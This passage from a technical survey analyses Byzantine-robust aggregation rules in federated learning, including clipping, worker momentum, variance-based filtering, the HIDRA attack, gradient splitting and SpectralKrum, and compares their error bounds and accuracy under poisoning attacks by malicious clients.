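Clipping alone does not easily explain the gains from clipping last. If the attackers' values fill the middle of the range, the server moves honest values onto them. With normal noise and a shift of 0.25s, clipping the 15 values that Bulyan selects would reduce the average error in a coordinate only from about 0.18s to 0.16s. Part of the improvement may be chance, since Bulyan's runs under this attack varied by 16 percentage points. The trimmed mean also reached 72.8%, so here clipping after multi-Krum recovers what Bulyan lost but does not improve on the simpler rule.

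Clipping first has a clearer effect because it makes Krum stricter. It pulls in the outer honest values, so honest gradients lie closer together and a shifted gradient stands out more. Based on average distances, the largest uniform shift that Krum accepts falls from 1.25s to roughly 0.7s or 0.8s. When clients have similar data, Min-Sum uses a shift of about 1s, which ordinary Krum accepts but the stricter version rejects. This fits the jump from 41.1% to 82.9%.

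However, clipping can also lead Krum to accept a gradient it would otherwise have rejected. Özfatura and colleagues observed this with centred clipping, which shortens any gradient that lies too far from the previous update. Applying it before multi-Krum lowered accuracy under the Min-Max attack from 86.9% to 43.0% when clients had different data. The clipped mean probably fails there for a similar reason.

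None of these attacks targeted the clipped mean specifically. Özfatura and colleagues show how much targeting can matter by attacking LASA, a defence that compares the size and signs of updates layer by layer. When clients had similar data, LASA kept 85% accuracy under the hybrid attack but only 55% under a version redesigned to target LASA. When clients' data differed, the redesigned attack lowered accuracy from 70% to 11%.

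### Reducing the noise with momentum

Since every limit on the attacker is a multiple of the honest noise, workers can also reduce the noise itself. With worker momentum, each worker i sends a running average of its gradients instead of its latest one:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ

Here gₜ is the worker's new gradient and β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to past gradients. If the noise is independent from round to round, the variance of the average settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times that of a single gradient. For β = 0.9 this is 1/19, so the standard deviation falls to 0.23s. Mini-batches would have to be 19 times as large to achieve the same reduction. The workers must do this averaging themselves, because if the server averages its updates after aggregation, the gradients it compares are as noisy as before.

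With β = 0.9, an attacker staying within one honest standard deviation can therefore shift a coordinate only 0.23 times as far in each round. These shifts add up, so the attacker's total effect over many rounds falls by the same factor. The total honest noise stays about the same, because each gradient still enters the updates with a combined weight of 1, spread over several rounds.

Momentum also makes each worker's message lag behind the true gradient. Older convergence proofs do not account for this lag, but Farhadkhani and colleagues prove convergence for several rules when fewer than half the workers are Byzantine. They assume only bounded noise and a cost function whose slope changes gradually, so the noise need not vanish as the gradient shrinks. In their experiments, some attacks still succeeded against momentum alone or a robust rule alone.

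The proof gives each rule a coefficient λ, such that the distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest messages is at most λ times the largest distance between two honest messages. For n = 39 workers, f = 9 of them Byzantine, λ is 0.6 for Brute, 2.2 for a variant of Krum, 6.6 for averaging around the median and 7.1 for the coordinate-wise median. The last two coefficients contain the factor min{2√(n − f), √d}, which stops growing once the model has more than 120 parameters. The error bound still grows with √d, however, because the largest distance between honest messages does.

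For a two-stage rule such as Bulyan, momentum makes the permitted shift smaller but leaves the mechanism unchanged. Krum still accepts the same multiple of the honest spread and discards as many honest gradients. In a model with a million parameters, a concentrated shift can still reach about 1,000 times the new, smaller standard deviation. Momentum also doesn't reduce lasting differences between clients' data. Özfatura and colleagues used momentum with β = 0.9 throughout, and Bulyan's accuracy still fell to 31%.

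### Filtering by the direction of greatest variance

A shift spread over a million coordinates is small in each one, but all of it lies along a single direction. **Filtering**, a method from robust statistics, looks for that direction. As Choudhary and colleagues describe it, the server gives every gradient the same weight and then repeats these steps:

1. It calculates the weighted mean and the direction v in which the gradients vary most.
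2. If the variance along v is below a threshold, it returns the mean.
3. Otherwise, it calculates τᵢ = ⟨Vᵢ − mean, v⟩², the squared distance of each gradient from the mean along v. It multiplies the gradient's weight by 1 − τᵢ/τ_max, where τ_max is the largest of these values.

Each pass removes at least the gradient farthest out along v. The threshold is usually between √20 (about 4.5) and 9 times the greatest variance expected among honest gradients, so that the server doesn't remove too many of them.

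Suppose a share ε of the gradients is malicious and lies at distance L from the honest mean, all in the same direction. These gradients add about ε(1 − ε)L² to the variance in that direction. If the honest standard deviation is 1 in every direction and the variance threshold is 4.5, then for 9 malicious gradients out of 39, L can be at most about 5. The malicious gradients then shift the mean by εL, or about 1.2. This shift doesn't depend on the number of parameters, d. In general the error is of order √ε, whereas coordinate-wise rules have an error of order √(εd).

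However, the honest gradients must have a standard deviation near 1 in every direction, which is impossible with few workers. As noted earlier, 30 honest gradients differ in at most 29 directions. In a model with a million parameters, the variance along each of these directions is therefore about 33,000, and the server has to raise its threshold accordingly. The attackers can then use L of about 920 and move the mean by about 210 standard deviations of a single coordinate. This is about half the error of 400 given earlier for the coordinate-wise median, but far more than 1.2.

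The same arithmetic helps explain a result for Divide-and-Conquer, a filter of this kind by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr that works on randomly reduced gradients. Özfatura and colleagues measured 33% accuracy under the hybrid sparse attack when clients had similar data and 10% when their data differed. The attack here made its larger shift in 5% of the parameters instead of 0.5%, so the whole shift is about 0.42σ long if all coordinates have the same spread. Five such gradients among 25 add a variance of about 0.028σ², while noise among the 20 honest clients adds about 0.04σ² in each of their directions. The attack therefore probably does not lie in the direction of greatest variance.

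### How splitting the gradient brings back √d

The standard exact method for finding the direction of greatest variance needs on the order of d³ operations for d parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that it takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters, which would mean nearly five years for a million. With a million parameters, the table of how each pair varies together would also take up four terabytes.

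Practical versions avoid this by cutting each gradient into chunks of, for example, 1,000 coordinates. The server filters each chunk separately and joins the results. The variance threshold then limits the error in each chunk but not in the whole gradient. If the errors in c chunks have equal length, the total error is √c times the error in one chunk. Since c is proportional to d, the total is again of order √(εd).

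The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean are the extreme case, with one coordinate per chunk. Larger chunks reduce the error, but it still grows with √d if the chunk size is fixed.

Choudhary and colleagues exploit this with an attack called HIDRA. In each chunk, the malicious clients submit the honest average minus a vector pointing in the same direction, which pulls the aggregate towards zero so that the model learns little. They choose the vector's length to keep the variance just below the threshold, so the filter removes nothing.

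The experiments used 100 clients with similar data, 20 of them malicious. The table shows by how many percentage points HIDRA lowered accuracy against filtering.

| Dataset | Parameters | Attackers know all gradients | Attackers know only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 320,000 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 320,000 | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 62 | 26 |

The attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7%. In several cases accuracy fell from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks lowered it by less than five points. Even with 5% of clients malicious, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST dropped by 74 points. The measured error grew with √d almost exactly as the theory predicts. With 1,700 chunks, as on CIFAR-10, the total error should be about 41 times the error in a single chunk.

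The filter used the same estimate of honest variance for every chunk. This gives attackers extra leeway in chunks where honest gradients vary less than the estimate, so a threshold fitted to each chunk might have reduced the damage. It would not have removed the factor √c, however, because the filter would still have to tolerate some honest noise in every chunk.

An attack that the filter catches can still slow training. An older attack on the trimmed mean produced no error in the 20 rounds that Choudhary and colleagues tested, because the filter removed every malicious gradient. But the filter removed them one at a time, with a slow calculation for each, and training took too long to finish.

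### Is the split necessary?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the problem inherently requires this much computation. They construct inputs in which the malicious gradients lie along two perpendicular directions. The difference between the plain mean and a good robust mean then points towards the malicious gradients, which identifies them and reveals the direction of greatest variance with little further computation. A much faster robust rule would therefore give a much faster way to find that direction for such inputs.

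This argument shows that the two problems are about equally hard, but not that both need d³ operations. Choudhary and colleagues note that approximate methods take on the order of n²d operations. When there are far fewer workers than parameters, even an exact calculation is feasible. The n gradients span at most n dimensions, so the server can find the direction of greatest variance from a table of their scalar products. With 100 clients and 1.7 million parameters, this takes about 17 billion multiplications, similar to calculating Krum's distances. HIDRA defeats the chunked implementations, but in these experiments the server could have avoided d³ operations without using chunks.

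The most direct attempt to remove the dimension factor is RandEigen, from *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*. It filters whole gradients in time nearly proportional to n·d. According to *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), it compresses the gradients at random before finding the direction of greatest variance. RandEigen doesn't require the variance of the honest gradients in advance. It stops filtering when the greatest variance hardly changes between passes, on the assumption that the remaining gradients are mostly honest.

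RandEigen provably achieves an error of the best possible order, which counters the claim that a dimension-free error takes too much computation to achieve. It does not remove the limit for small groups, because the honest gradients still vary widely in a few directions. This matters for theoretical work that uses the dimension-free error. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (2026), which analyzes training without a central server, gives filtering an error √d times smaller than that of coordinate-wise rules, but a chunked implementation would not achieve this.

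### Splitting or projecting before selection

Splitting gradients can help a distance-based rule even though it weakens filtering. Gradient splitting (GAS), a 2023 method, cuts each gradient into pieces and applies a rule such as multi-Krum or Bulyan to the pieces. Özfatura and colleagues split the gradient of a 700,000-parameter model into 1,000 pieces of about 700 coordinates each. This reduces the distance budget for a shift in one coordinate from about 840s to 26s.

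Splitting the vector into smaller pieces neither helps nor hinders an attacker who spreads a shift evenly over all coordinates. The shift has the same length relative to the honest noise in every piece, so the attacker can use the full allowance in each of the 1,000 pieces, and the total shift is again about s√d.

The table compares accuracy with and without splitting over the same ten attack variants as before, in percent.

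| Base rule and client data | Average, whole gradient | Average, split | Lowest, whole gradient | Lowest, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulyan, similar data | 54.9 | 72.2 | 31.3 | 49.9 |
| Multi-Krum, similar data | 56.6 | 68.5 | 14.5 | 47.1 |
| Bulyan, different data | 41.9 | 59.3 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| Multi-Krum, different data | 52.8 | 48.1 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

When clients have similar data, splitting clearly improves both rules. This is partly because the hybrid attack puts many of its larger shifts into the network's last layer, where they stand out once the server examines that layer in pieces. When the attackers limited how many larger shifts they put there, accuracy with split Bulyan fell from 74.8% to 52.5%. When clients' data differed, the same change lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 9.2%, which is no better than guessing.

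Splitting also improved Bulyan's accuracy against the standard small shift, from 47.1% to 81.1% when clients had similar data. The reason is less clear here, since this shift looks much the same in every piece.

*SpectralKrum* reduces the dimension by learning a small set of directions, typically 20 to 100, from about 50 past updates. It assumes that honest training mostly moves the model along a few directions. The server runs Krum on the gradients' components in the learned directions, where much less noise masks a concentrated shift. By contrast, the random projection discussed earlier preserves the distances between gradients and therefore also the attacker's margin.

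The server then measures each selected gradient's remainder, the part the projection left out, and rejects the gradient if its remainder is longer than those of 98% of past updates. This threshold may be too strict for honest clients. Past updates are averages of several gradients, so they contain less noise than a single gradient, and the projection directions were chosen to fit them. In a large model, most honest gradients could fail the test. If all of them do, the server keeps the gradient with the smallest remainder, and an attacker can make its remainder small by sending a nearly noise-free vector.

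In tests on CIFAR-10 where clients held very different data, SpectralKrum was competitive against attacks that pushed the model in an unusual direction, including some designed to imitate or gradually shift the learned directions. It had no consistent advantage over simpler rules against Min-Max or training on wrong labels, because the malicious updates lay largely in the same directions as the honest ones.
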